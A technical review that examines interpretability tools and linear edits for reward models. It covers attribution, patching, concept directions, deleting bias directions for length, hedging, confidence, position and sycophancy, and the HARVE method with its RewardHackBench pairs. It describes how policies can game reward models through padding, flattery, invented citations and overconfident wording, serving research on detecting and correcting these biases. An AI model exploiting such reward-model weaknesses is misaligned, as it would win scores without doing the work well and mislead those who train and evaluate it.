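The names of the objectives do not reliably indicate what the score depends on. The example prompt in the model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, asks for synonyms of "beautiful". On that prompt, code complexity has the largest coefficient by magnitude, at 0.199, followed by verbosity at −0.109. One plausible reason is that the objectives overlap so much that the gating network can use one in place of another.

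An analysis of ArmoRM posted on a forum in 2026 found such an overlap. Across 1,600 responses, the rank correlation was 0.86 between the outputs it labelled safety and honesty, and 0.84 between those it labelled safety and harmlessness. But ArmoRM has no harmlessness objective, and several of the analysis's other labels don't match the official list either. The correlations are therefore fairly good evidence that many of the outputs move together, but much weaker evidence of which ones do.

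The same analysis found that the 19 weight vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, which may look like a contradiction. It isn't one, because the covariance between two outputs is

Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) = wᵢ · Σ wⱼ

where Σ here is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If safer responses also tend to be more honest, hidden states vary along both directions at once, and two perpendicular weight vectors give correlated scores. The overlap can come entirely from the backbone and the data.

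Nadaf's explanation of the ArmoRM depths is doubtful because Wang and colleagues never retrained the layers. ArmoRM therefore has the same hidden states as FsfairX, an ordinary model with one score. Multi-objective training cannot have changed the layer at which a preference forms, only the direction along which the lens measures it.

The library also uses a direction that ArmoRM doesn't, the plain average of the 19 weight vectors. This average counts verbosity in a response's favour, and ArmoRM never outputs the resulting number. When the final gap is tiny, as it is for correctness, a chance fluctuation in an early layer can easily pass the halfway mark. Running the lens on these same layers with FsfairX's original head would be a simple way to find out how much of the difference from Skywork is due to the backbone.

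### Splitting the score into contributions

The second tool is attribution. Since the residual stream after the last layer is a sum of the token's starting vector and 64 additions, its dot product with w is a sum of 65 contributions. For a pair of responses, the library subtracts the contributions for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, which shows how much of the gap each part supplies. (The split is exact only before the final normalisation, which divides the two responses by different amounts.)

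The last MLPs contribute most to the preference. In the Skywork model, the MLP in layer 32 was among the ten largest contributors for 199 of the 200 helpfulness pairs, the one in layer 31 for 196, and the one in layer 30 for 186. If the top ten were chosen at random, each part would appear for about 31 pairs. The final MLP of ArmoRM was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs of each kind, but the parts ranked below it varied more. For safety pairs, the MLP in layer 13 was the second most frequent top-ten contributor.

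Nadaf also compared the top-ten lists for different kinds of pairs. Any two lists shared nine or ten members in Skywork and six to eight in ArmoRM. So for Skywork, attribution produces nearly the same list whether the pairs are about safety or verbosity. Someone who wanted to remove a verbosity bias without harming helpfulness would learn only that both pass through the last few layers.

The method itself is also biased towards late layers. In the example of the factual error, layer 10 detects the error and layer 30 lowers the score. Attribution assigns the whole effect to layer 30 and none to layer 10, because layer 10's output is at right angles to w. Research on ordinary language models has found the same pattern. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing early layers has large effects on the output, although those layers contribute almost nothing to it directly. According to *Every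 Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), direct attribution becomes less reliable with distance from the output, which is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

### Swapping parts between responses

Patching measures how the score changes when one part's output is replaced. By default, the library runs the network on the preferred response but replaces one part's output with its output for the rejected response. The later layers then run as usual, and the drop in score is the part's patching effect. The library can also replace a part's output with zeros, or patch in the opposite direction to test whether one part is enough to raise the rejected response's score.

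Patching all 64 parts takes about 30 minutes per pair on an A100 graphics processor, while attribution takes about ten seconds. Nadaf therefore patched only the first helpfulness, correctness and safety pairs (one of each) in each model. For each pair, Nadaf ranked the 64 parts by the size of their attribution and by the size of their patching effect, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

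| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The parts with the largest attributions differed from those with the largest patching effects. For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the largest attributions came from the MLPs in layers 32, 31 and 30, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The largest patching effects came from the MLP in layer 1 (30.31 points), the MLP in layer 2 (11.53) and the attention part of layer 1 (6.09). The late MLPs had patching effects near zero. For correctness, the middle layers had the largest patching effects, led by the attention parts of layers 12, 10 and 15.

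Nadaf gives two reasons for the mismatch. Early layers matter because later layers build on them, and late layers can be replaced because other paths through the network compensate. The first reason is sound and follows from the example of layers 10 and 30, where patching layer 10 removes the record of the error, so layer 30 no longer lowers the score.

Deleting a component can also make it look less important than it is, because later components adjust and partly restore the behaviour, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes. In *The Hydra Effect*, this compensation was strongest when the deleted layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network.

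But compensation cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because no layer comes after it. Its output at the last token passes only through the normalisation before reaching w. If it supplies 5.60 points of the gap, replacing its output at that token with its output for the rejected response should lower the score by roughly 5.60 points, apart from the effect of rescaling. Attribution and patching should nearly agree in very late layers, and *The Hydra Effect* found that such layers have almost only direct effects.

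A more likely explanation is the way the library copies activations between texts of different lengths, which makes patching measure something different from attribution. The library matches tokens by position, so the output for the fiftieth token of one text replaces the output for the fiftieth token of the other, and it stops where the shorter text ends. If the rejected response is shorter, the patch never reaches the last token of the preferred one. Patching the final MLP then has exactly zero effect, because its outputs at other tokens cannot affect the score. If the rejected response is longer, the last token of the preferred one gets an activation from the middle of a sentence.

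The same copying may exaggerate the early effects. Replacing every part with its counterpart from the rejected response would change the preferred response's score by exactly the gap between the two scores. That gap averaged 6.4 points for helpfulness pairs, yet patching the first MLP alone changed the score by 30.31. Unless this pair had an unusually large gap, the patch must have put the network in a state that neither text would produce. That isn't surprising, because the first MLP processes words individually, so after the patch its output represents one word while the rest of the residual stream represents another. The effect shows that the network needs coherent input, but it doesn't show that layer 1 holds the preference for helpful answers.

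The library can check for such unnatural states by comparing a patched activation with the usual range for that part of the network. Nadaf gives no results from this check for the tested pairs.

The average of −0.256 deserves little weight because it comes from only three pairs, as Nadaf acknowledges, and the copying method probably pushes it down. For the ArmoRM correctness pair, the result also depends on the choice of statistic, since the ordinary correlation is +0.42 and the rank correlation is +0.125. Nadaf's advice on the library's download page, to explore with attribution and confirm with patching, still holds because theory and the work on language models both support it.

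Researchers could run better tests by patching only the last token, or by using pairs of equal length that differ in a few words. They could also test many more pairs with attribution patching, a fast estimate of patching that uses gradients to account for how later layers would respond. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with full patching in models that control robots. The rank correlation was 0.972 in one model, but in another the estimate predicted a large positive effect where patching found a negative one. Researchers would therefore have to check the estimate against full patching before relying on it in a reward model.

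### Hacking probes and concept directions

The library also has built-in probes for reward hacking. Each compares a neutral text with a version that is longer, more confident, more heavily formatted, more flattering or more repetitive. The length probe uses three pairs, the repetition probe one, and the others two each. Nadaf reports the results as Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

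This number, d, is almost meaningless with only two pairs. If the biased texts score 1.0 and 1.1 points lower than the neutral ones, d is about −15. If they score 1.0 and 2.0 points lower, d is about −2, although the average penalty is larger. ArmoRM therefore doesn't necessarily penalise flattery more than Skywork, even though its value for sycophancy is −11.92 and Skywork's is −5.82. The repetition probe has only one pair, so there is no spread and it returns infinity. Nadaf advises users to supply at least 30 pairs of their own for each bias.

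The six concept directions in the Skywork model may be stronger evidence. Nadaf treats their cosines with w as observations and their slopes, the reward points gained per unit of the direction added to the residual stream, as a causal test. Whether the slopes provide evidence beyond the cosines depends on where in the network the vector is added.

By default, the library adds it at the last token after the final layer. Only the normalisation and w come after that point. If s is the size by which the normalisation divides, adding α units of a direction v changes the score by about

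α (w · v) / s = α × (length of w) × cosine / s

Each slope should then be the cosine times a constant, and the measured slopes fit this closely:

| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
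| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The straight lines also follow from the arithmetic, as long as the added vector is short compared with the residual stream. The slopes therefore provide no evidence about the concepts beyond what the cosines already provide. In ArmoRM the ratio varies by about a factor of two, from 0.046 to 0.10, probably because Nadaf computed the cosines with the average of the 19 weight vectors, while the score uses a different mixture.

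A more informative experiment would add the vector in a middle layer, so that the remaining layers process it, and compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length. If only the agreement vector raised the score, that would be evidence that the network uses this direction to represent agreement.

This matters for editing because Nadaf names agreement as a candidate for removal from the Skywork head. But the model scored flattering agreement lower in the sycophancy probe. Nadaf suggests that the model scores substantive agreement higher and flattery lower. If so, removing the agreement direction would also remove a useful preference. Two pairs are too few to establish whether this explanation is right, and the cosine can't establish it either, because it doesn't distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement.

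### Where a preference is read and where it is written

A reward model's sensitivity to hacking depends on both its backbone and its reward head. If the hidden states for two responses differ by t units along a direction v, that difference contributes t (w · v) to the score gap, where w is the reward head's weight vector. The backbone determines t, and the reward head determines w · v. The contribution is zero if either factor is zero, so a developer can remove the bias by changing either one.

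The head converts hidden states into a score, and anyone with the weights can compute this step. ArmoRM shows how much the head can matter. Wang and colleagues kept the FsfairX backbone frozen, so the two models produce identical hidden states and differ only in how they convert them into scores. On RewardBench, FsfairX scored 83.6 and ArmoRM 89.0. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on the harder chat comparisons but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on the easier ones. The hidden states therefore already contained information about quality that the original head was not using well.

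This is encouraging for head editing but doesn't test it cleanly. ArmoRM's head changes with the prompt, and Wang and colleagues trained it on ratings and preference pairs from many datasets. Subtracting a few directions from one fixed vector is much more constrained.

It is harder to locate where the preference forms in the hidden state. Part of it forms before reward training, because developers start from a language model that already represents a great deal about text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models. The models differed significantly along several dimensions of human values, and the paper traces these differences to the underlying language models.

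In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for where the preference forms at the level of single neurons. They trained 54 small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. In each model, they zeroed out the 10% of neurons that were most active on the relevant data. This lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points, and the helpfulness models' accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points.

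Nearly half of the selected neurons were the same for both goals. These shared neurons made up just under 5% of the network, where two unrelated selections of a tenth would share about 1%. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of the shared neurons from the single-goal models into the model trained on both, the helpfulness version and the harmlessness version pushed it in opposite directions. This is better causal evidence than swapping activity between unrelated texts, and it suggests that different preferences compete for the same parts of the network. (Some sharing is likely anyway, because all the models of one kind started from the same language model and some neurons are active on almost any text.)

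One of their results bears directly on hacking. The helpfulness models were only 21% to 41% accurate on adversarial tests in which the wrong response looks helpful but doesn't follow the instruction. Setting the helpfulness neurons to zero raised these accuracies by 6 to 12 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary comparisons, from 87% to 69% on one set. Guessing gives 50% on both kinds of test, and nearly all the results moved towards that figure. So the neurons carried the signal that made the models right on ordinary pairs and wrong on adversarial ones, and removing them weakened that signal without making the models better at telling good responses from bad.

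A head edit can run into the same problem if the backbone represents real helpfulness and the appearance of helpfulness along one direction, because changing w then raises or lowers the weight on both together. When the directions differ, a developer can change the weight on each separately without knowing which layers or neurons produced them.

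## Can a known bias be removed by deleting one direction?

Fein and colleagues tried to remove known biases from five reward models by deleting single directions. The biases involved length, hedging, stated confidence, an answer's position in a list, and agreement with the user. The edit worked well for length and hedging, and in some models for stated confidence and position, but it failed for agreement with the user. They also found that scores vary with how closely a reply resembles the writing of particular language models, and judged that deleting a single direction could not correct this.

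In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already trained a linear probe to detect sycophantic replies and used its output as a penalty on the scores of two open reward models, Starling-RM and UltraRM. Best-of-N selection with the corrected scores produced less sycophantic replies. With a penalty, the developer has to decide how many points a sycophantic reply should lose. Deleting a direction leaves less to decide, because at an edit strength of 1 the score no longer depends on that direction.

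### How the edit works

Three of the five reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which is newer than the Skywork model Nadaf examined. They share a training pipeline but start from different language models. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the team behind RewardBench 2. The fifth, called DeBERTa after its underlying language model, is an OpenAssistant model from 2023. It scores 26.4% on RewardBench 2, barely better than guessing, so it is useful mainly as an example of strong, uncorrected biases.

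For each bias, Fein and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that differ in one attribute and ran them through the reward model. They computed the difference-of-means direction p from the final hidden states and subtracted the component along p from every new hidden state. The edit strength was 1 in every experiment except the one on stated confidence.

Some biases need several directions, which Fein and colleagues first made perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt procedure. For example, if p₁ = (1, 0) and p₂ = (0.6, 0.8), subtracting 0.6 p₁ from p₂ leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length one. Each later direction loses its components along all the earlier ones. The order of the directions doesn't affect the edit, because they span the same subspace in any order.

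At strength 1, the two groups of texts that defined p get the same average score after the edit, whatever p represents. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a check for the targeted feature on the same kind of data is therefore guaranteed to pass. More useful tests measure what the arithmetic doesn't guarantee, such as whether the reward model still scores right answers above wrong ones and whether the edit works on other kinds of text.

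### Length

For length, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They had a small language model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be longer, averaging 477 words. The length direction is the average shift from the shorter correct solution to the longer one.

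The test measures how often the reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. A model without a length bias should do so equally often whether the correct solution is concise or wordy.

DeBERTa was no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but it ranked the wordy version highest 83.7% of the time. After the edit, this figure fell to 46.6%. The edit should cause this drop, because DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and its apparent accuracy on the wordy versions came from their length.

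AllenAI-Llama-8B had the opposite problem. It often scored a wordy correct solution below a shorter incorrect one, so its accuracy on wordy solutions was 56.2%. The edit raised this to 75.5%. Several of the newer models also penalise length, and Fein and colleagues trace the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long replies.

Deleting the length direction corrects both models because it brings their sensitivity to that direction to zero, whether the sensitivity was positive, as in DeBERTa, or negative, as in AllenAI-Llama-8B. An ordinary length penalty, which subtracts points for every extra word, would have helped DeBERTa but made AllenAI-Llama-8B worse.

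The results on RewardBench 2 are harder to interpret. Fein and colleagues deleted the direction they had found on maths problems and measured the rank correlation between score and length over all replies. In DeBERTa, the correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067, which shows that the direction carries over to very different text, but in AllenAI-Llama-8B it rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised padding in maths solutions but gave longer replies higher scores on RewardBench 2, even before the edit. Both can be true because the longer replies on RewardBench 2 may be better, or may belong to prompts on which all replies score high. If the model was also penalising length itself, removing that penalty would strengthen the positive correlation between length and score. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise in correlation this way, as a reduction of over-correction, though a growing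 length bias would also raise it. Comparing replies to the same prompt is a better check. Their best-of-N tests do this, and in them the length edit moved the correlation closer to zero in all five models on average.

### Hedging

The hedging direction comes from an even simpler contrast between two replies to the same question. One begins with "The answer is" and the other with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Both then give the same answer, so the difference between them can't come from correctness.

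Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can do a task should rank replies in this order, from best to worst: correct and direct, correct but hedged, incorrect but hedged, incorrect and direct. An incorrect reply that admits doubt is less misleading than one that doesn't.

The unedited models mostly penalised hedging instead. On GSM8K questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged incorrect answer above the same answer stated flatly only 0.7% of the time. Hedging the correct answer also made the models more likely to rank an incorrect one above it. Fein and colleagues measured this penalty as the percentage points of accuracy lost on multiple-choice maths, MMLU exam questions, PlausibleQA and BigBench.

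The table gives the penalty and how often the direct version of the correct answer scored above the hedged version. These frequencies are averaged over the four question sets and split by whether the model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly.

| Reward model | Hedging penalty, before → after | Direct version wins when the model was right | Direct version wins when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
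| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 70% → 59% | 54% → 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 99% → 63% | 91% → 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 97% → 68% | 92% → 48% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 95% → 72% | 74% → 33% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 98% → 65% | 94% → 39% |

The edit nearly removes the penalty in the four newer models. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version higher almost every time, whether or not it had got the question right. Afterwards, it did so for 65% of the questions it got right and 39% of those it got wrong. Fein and colleagues conclude that the strength of the preference now follows the model's true uncertainty. A large fixed penalty may have been hiding this smaller signal.

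However, some of this pattern would appear even without such a signal, because a score depends partly on accidents of wording. If the direct correct answer happens to score high, the model is more likely to be counted as right on that question, and the direct answer is also more likely to beat its hedged version. DeBERTa's results give an idea of the size of this selection effect. Its accuracy on these questions works out at about 50%, so its scores can reflect little real uncertainty, but its figures after the edit still differ by 19 points between right and wrong cases. The difference is 20 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B, about 25 for the other two Skywork models and 38 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Only AllenAI-Llama-8B clearly exceeds what selection alone might produce. Sorting the questions with one wording of the answer and testing hedging on another would show whether selection explains the differences.

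The hedging edit also has some effect outside these question sets. On RewardBench 2, it changed the models' top-ranked reply in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each of these replies expressed, from 1 to 10, and was not told which model version had chosen it. The new top replies averaged 3.29, and the ones they replaced averaged 2.40. The direction therefore captures hedging in ordinary replies as well as in the phrase that defined it, though the shift is modest.

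### Stated confidence

Deleting a direction completely isn't always best. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to correct answers and recorded which version scored highest. They computed the rank correlation between the top-scoring version's confidence level and whether the reward model had originally picked the correct answer. A positive correlation means the model favours high-confidence statements mainly on questions it can answer. They found a direction for each confidence level, made the directions perpendicular to one another and subtracted them at three strengths.

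| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation in both Qwen-based models, but it eliminated most of a fairly good correlation in the two Llama-based models. Half-strength removal helped AllenAI-Llama-8B but had no measurable effect on Skywork-Llama-8B, where the gain of 0.003 was well within the margin of error.

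A strength of 1.5 left almost no correlation in the three Skywork models and little in AllenAI-Llama-8B. That strength reverses the sign of the sensitivity to each direction and halves its size. A model that favoured "high" on nearly every question would probably now favour "low" on nearly every question, which is just as uninformative.

Hedging and confidence therefore need different treatment, even though they sound like the same thing. In a well-calibrated model, the score for "confidence: high" should depend on whether the answer is right, so the confidence directions contain useful information as well as bias. A developer would need questions with known answers to measure how much of each they contain, and would have to choose the strength of the edit separately for every model.

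### Position

Language models often favour an option in a multiple-choice question because of its place in the list. Fein and colleagues found the same bias in reward models. They moved the correct answer through positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions.

The edit reduced DeBERTa's bias towards the last option from 27.7 to 4.3 points on maths and from 26.7 to 2.7 on PlausibleQA. AllenAI-Llama-8B's bias fell on three question sets, for example from 10.8 to 7.9 on maths, but rose slightly on BigBench. The edit had almost no effect on Skywork-Llama-8B, whose bias went from 7.6 to 7.7 on maths and stayed at 5.9 on PlausibleQA.

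They also listed the options in a sentence rather than labelling them with letters, and compared accuracy when the correct answer came first with accuracy when it came last. This time Skywork-Llama-8B's gap on maths fell from 24.3 to 19.1 points, which is still large. On MMLU, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's gap grew from 3.3 to 5.5 points. The same method thus nearly removes position bias in an old model but barely reduces it in the best new one.

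### What the edits cost

On RewardBench 2, the five models' average accuracy was 70.1% before editing and 69.3% with all the edits applied. Fein and colleagues ran a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin chosen beforehand. Every edit passed with a margin of five percentage points.

A five-point limit on accuracy loss is generous. It was chosen because it is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so an edit could pass even if it moved a reward model from first place to fifth. The actual losses were much smaller. Without DeBERTa, which had no accuracy to lose, average accuracy fell by about one point, from 81.1% to 80.1%. The largest loss among the newer models was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B with the length edit.

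Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and the edits changed the gaps between scores much more than their order. In Skywork-Llama-8B, removing the position, length and hedging directions cut the average gap between the chosen and the rejected reply from 20.2 points to 5.0. Removing the hedging direction alone cut it to 5.2, but accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 89.3%.

Because the score is linear in the final hidden state, removing the hedging direction p changes the average gap between right and wrong replies by exactly p's contribution. On RewardBench 2, that contribution was about three quarters of the gap. Hedging alone seems unlikely to explain most of the difference between right and wrong replies about maths, safety and facts, so the direction probably carries a good deal of other information, even though the two texts that defined it differ by only a few words.

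Fein and colleagues see the narrower gap as a sign that the edit removed spurious influences on the score. But the deleted direction may also have carried real information about quality that other directions carry too, which would explain why the replies' ranking hardly changed. If so, the edited model could do worse on replies where those other directions are less informative.

The hedging edit reduced the average gap from 10.7 to 7.6 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but raised it slightly, from 2.8 to 2.9, in AllenAI-Llama-8B. In reinforcement learning, a smaller gap would make the penalty for drifting from the starting model weigh more heavily against the reward. A developer could multiply the scores by a constant to restore the original average gap, but this wouldn't recover the information that was along p.

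### Agreement with the user

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is 5". They first looked only at questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement highest in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which agreed with nearly every correct suggestion, also agreed with 58% of the wrong ones.

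The sycophancy direction is the average hidden state of replies that agree with the user minus the average for replies that give another answer. The next table shows the effect of deleting it, averaged over the four question sets. A wrong suggestion counts as harmful if the model would otherwise answer correctly, and a right suggestion counts as helpful if the model would otherwise answer incorrectly.

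| Reward model | Follows a harmful suggestion, before → after | Follows a helpful suggestion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

In every model, the edit reduced helpful agreement more than harmful agreement. The gap was largest in AllenAI-Llama-8B, where helpful agreement fell by 54 points and harmful agreement by only 2. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user lies along the same direction in the hidden state as useful signals.

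The loss of helpful agreement is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because an edit that removed only the bias would also cause it. Suppose a reward model adds two points to any reply that agrees with the user. If the correct answer would otherwise lead by one point, a user's wrong suggestion makes the wrong answer win by one. If the correct answer would otherwise trail by one point, a user's correct suggestion makes it win by one. Deleting the bonus removes both effects. On questions the model can't answer, it can't distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones, so any edit that stops it deferring to users must also lose the cases where deferring helped.

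Whether this counts as damage depends on what the developer wants. A user's suggestion is evidence, so it should arguably affect the score when the reward model is uncertain. But Fein and colleagues wanted length to have no effect when correctness was held fixed, so DeBERTa's fall to 46.6% counted as a success.

With the agreement direction deleted, AllenAI-Llama-8B still followed half of the harmful suggestions, and on maths its rate rose from 76% to 89%. These figures cover only questions that the model gets right when nobody suggests anything, so if agreement were a fixed bonus, deleting it should bring them close to zero. A wrong suggestion must therefore also affect the score in some way that the agreement direction doesn't capture. For example, the backbone's input includes the suggestion, which could change how the backbone represents the correct reply, and a single subtraction at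 the end would not undo that change.

### Would a better contrast separate the two kinds of agreement?

The pairs used to find the sycophancy direction contrast agreement with disagreement, whether or not the user is right, so the direction should represent agreement in general. Experiments on chat models, which write replies rather than score them, suggest that the choice of pairs matters.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of each topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". A model that agrees with both is following the user. Buchan computed an agreement-versus-disagreement direction at layer 8 and used it to push the model towards disagreement as it generated responses. Before this change, the model agreed about equally often with the sycophantic topics and with plainly true statements, such as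 "the Earth is round". The change reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with the true statements by 14%.

The two kinds of agreement occupied largely different subspaces at that layer, but the direction overlapped equally with both. The layer therefore contained information for telling them apart that the direction didn't capture. These results come from a case study of one small model, and the same method had little effect on a second, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

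Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, also used difference-of-means directions, but computed separate ones for agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims. They included only questions that the model could answer under a neutral prompt. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two directions were almost the same in the early layers (cosine about 0.99). By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and adding either direction mainly changed the kind of agreement it represented. The same separation appeared in several other models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

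This counts against the idea that sycophancy is too complex for any linear method. Difference-of-means directions can separate the two kinds of agreement in a chat model if the examples used to compute them keep the two kinds apart. But in Qwen3-30B-Instruct the directions became partly aligned again from layer 30 onwards, and a reward head reads only the last layer. The distinction could therefore be clear in a reward model's middle layers and weak in its last. Consistent with this, Fein and colleagues found in a separate test that a linear classifier on the final hidden states did poorly at telling helpful from harmful agreement.

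A developer can't just delete the direction that separates agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones, either. These two groups of replies also differ in whether they are correct, so the direction partly represents correctness, which the reward head should use. The developer needs an agreement direction that doesn't also represent correctness. Finding one would require examples in which the agreeing reply is right exactly as often as the disagreeing one.

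### The style of particular models

Fein and colleagues discovered the last bias when they tested whether reward models favour replies that resemble a particular language model's writing. For each of ten language models, they took the log-probability that the model assigns to a reply and divided it by the reply's length in bytes. They then subtracted the median of this value for the other nine models. If a reply gets −0.50 from one model and a median of −0.60 from the rest, the result is +0.10, meaning that the reply is more typical of that model than of the others. They correlated this result with the reward model's score over 4,800 replies to prompts from real users.

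The correlations were small on average, at 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute size, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to replies typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in score ranks.

Unlike the matched maths solutions, these correlations don't establish a bias. Replies typical of a capable language model may simply be better, and the fact that five reward models with different origins all favour the same language model's style suggests this. The reward models also don't seem to favour styles from their own family. Skywork-Qwen-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with the style of Qwen3-8B and 0.17 with that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An experiment that rewrote the same content in different models' styles would be more convincing.

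The case against a linear edit here also rests more on argument than on a failed attempt. Fein and colleagues argue that one global correction cannot work because the style signal is mixed up with content and comes from many sources that vary with the prompt. That is plausible, but the same argument could have been made about length before anyone tried matched pairs.

### Is the complexity in the bias, the probe or the data?

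Fein and colleagues sort these biases into two classes. They call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases, which a linear edit can largely correct. They call sycophancy and model style high-complexity biases, which they describe as entangled with other features and dependent on context. They use the labels only to describe which biases a simple fix can correct, and make no claim about the true geometry of the hidden space.

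Fein and colleagues' complexity labels are a useful summary of their experiments. For a developer with limited time, length is a better place to start than sycophancy. The labels are less convincing as descriptions of the biases themselves, because the results also varied with the reward model. Position is labeled low-complexity, but the multiple-choice edit had no effect on Skywork-Llama-8B. For stated confidence, the direction had to be removed fully in one model but only by half in another. Fein and colleagues also note that smaller or differently trained models can spread the same bias over several directions.

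The examples used to find the direction also matter. For their best-of-N test on open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new length direction instead of reusing the one from maths problems. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu and colleagues criticise earlier edits for applying a fixed correction to a bias chosen in advance. They report that their own edits to the reward head made policies less sycophantic at about the same judged quality. If that result is sound, a linear edit can reduce at least some sycophancy.

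Length is easier to isolate than agreement in the data a developer can make. A correct solution stays correct when someone pads it out, so the wordy and concise versions can differ only in length. But if the user has claimed that the answer is 5, changing a reply from agreeing to disagreeing also changes whether it is right, so a single pair can't isolate agreement unless both answers are wrong. Otherwise, correctness can cancel out only on average, over many prompts in which the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Fein and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on the training data, in which features such as agreement correlate with quality and with each other.

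The contrast could therefore explain much of sycophancy's apparent complexity, but probably not all of it. A direction built from balanced examples should do less harm to justified agreement on questions the model can answer. It would not remove the effect of the harmful suggestions that AllenAI-Llama-8B still followed after the edit, if those suggestions work by changing how the backbone represents the correct reply.

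## How does HARVE edit the reward head against hacking?

HARVE (hacking-aware reward-head vector editing), published by Liu, Bo and colleagues in June 2026, starts from the reward model's own mistakes, whereas Fein and colleagues started from a named bias and wrote texts to isolate it. HARVE takes matched gold and hacked responses, keeps the pairs in which the hacked response scores higher, and uses the average difference between the two responses to edit the reward head. This way, nobody has to guess which property of the text misled the model. However, this average contains everything that sets the hacked responses apart, including the fact that they are worse answers.

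### RewardHackBench

The pairs come from RewardHackBench, which the HARVE team built alongside the method. It has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of hack. Eight of these kinds, with 784 pairs, concern law. The table's last column shows how many of the study's eight reward models did badly enough on each kind for HARVE to target it.

| Kind of hack | What the hacked response does | Pairs | Models targeted |
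|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites invented court cases | 89 | 2 |
| Legalese padding | Rewrites the gold response in heavier legal language | 99 | 2 |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the point | 96 | 7 |
| Missing elements | Leaves out one part of a legal test | 100 | 8 |
| Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 100 | 0 |
| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards the outcome the user seems to want | 100 | 2 |
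| Safety disclaimers | Gives legal disclaimers in place of an answer | 100 | 2 |
| Hedge stripping | Drops words such as "likely" and states conclusions as certain | 100 | 8 |

The other five kinds, which total 419 pairs, come from LLMBar, an older test of instruction-following. Some of its hacked responses are good answers to a different question, and others read well but contain errors or ignore the instruction.

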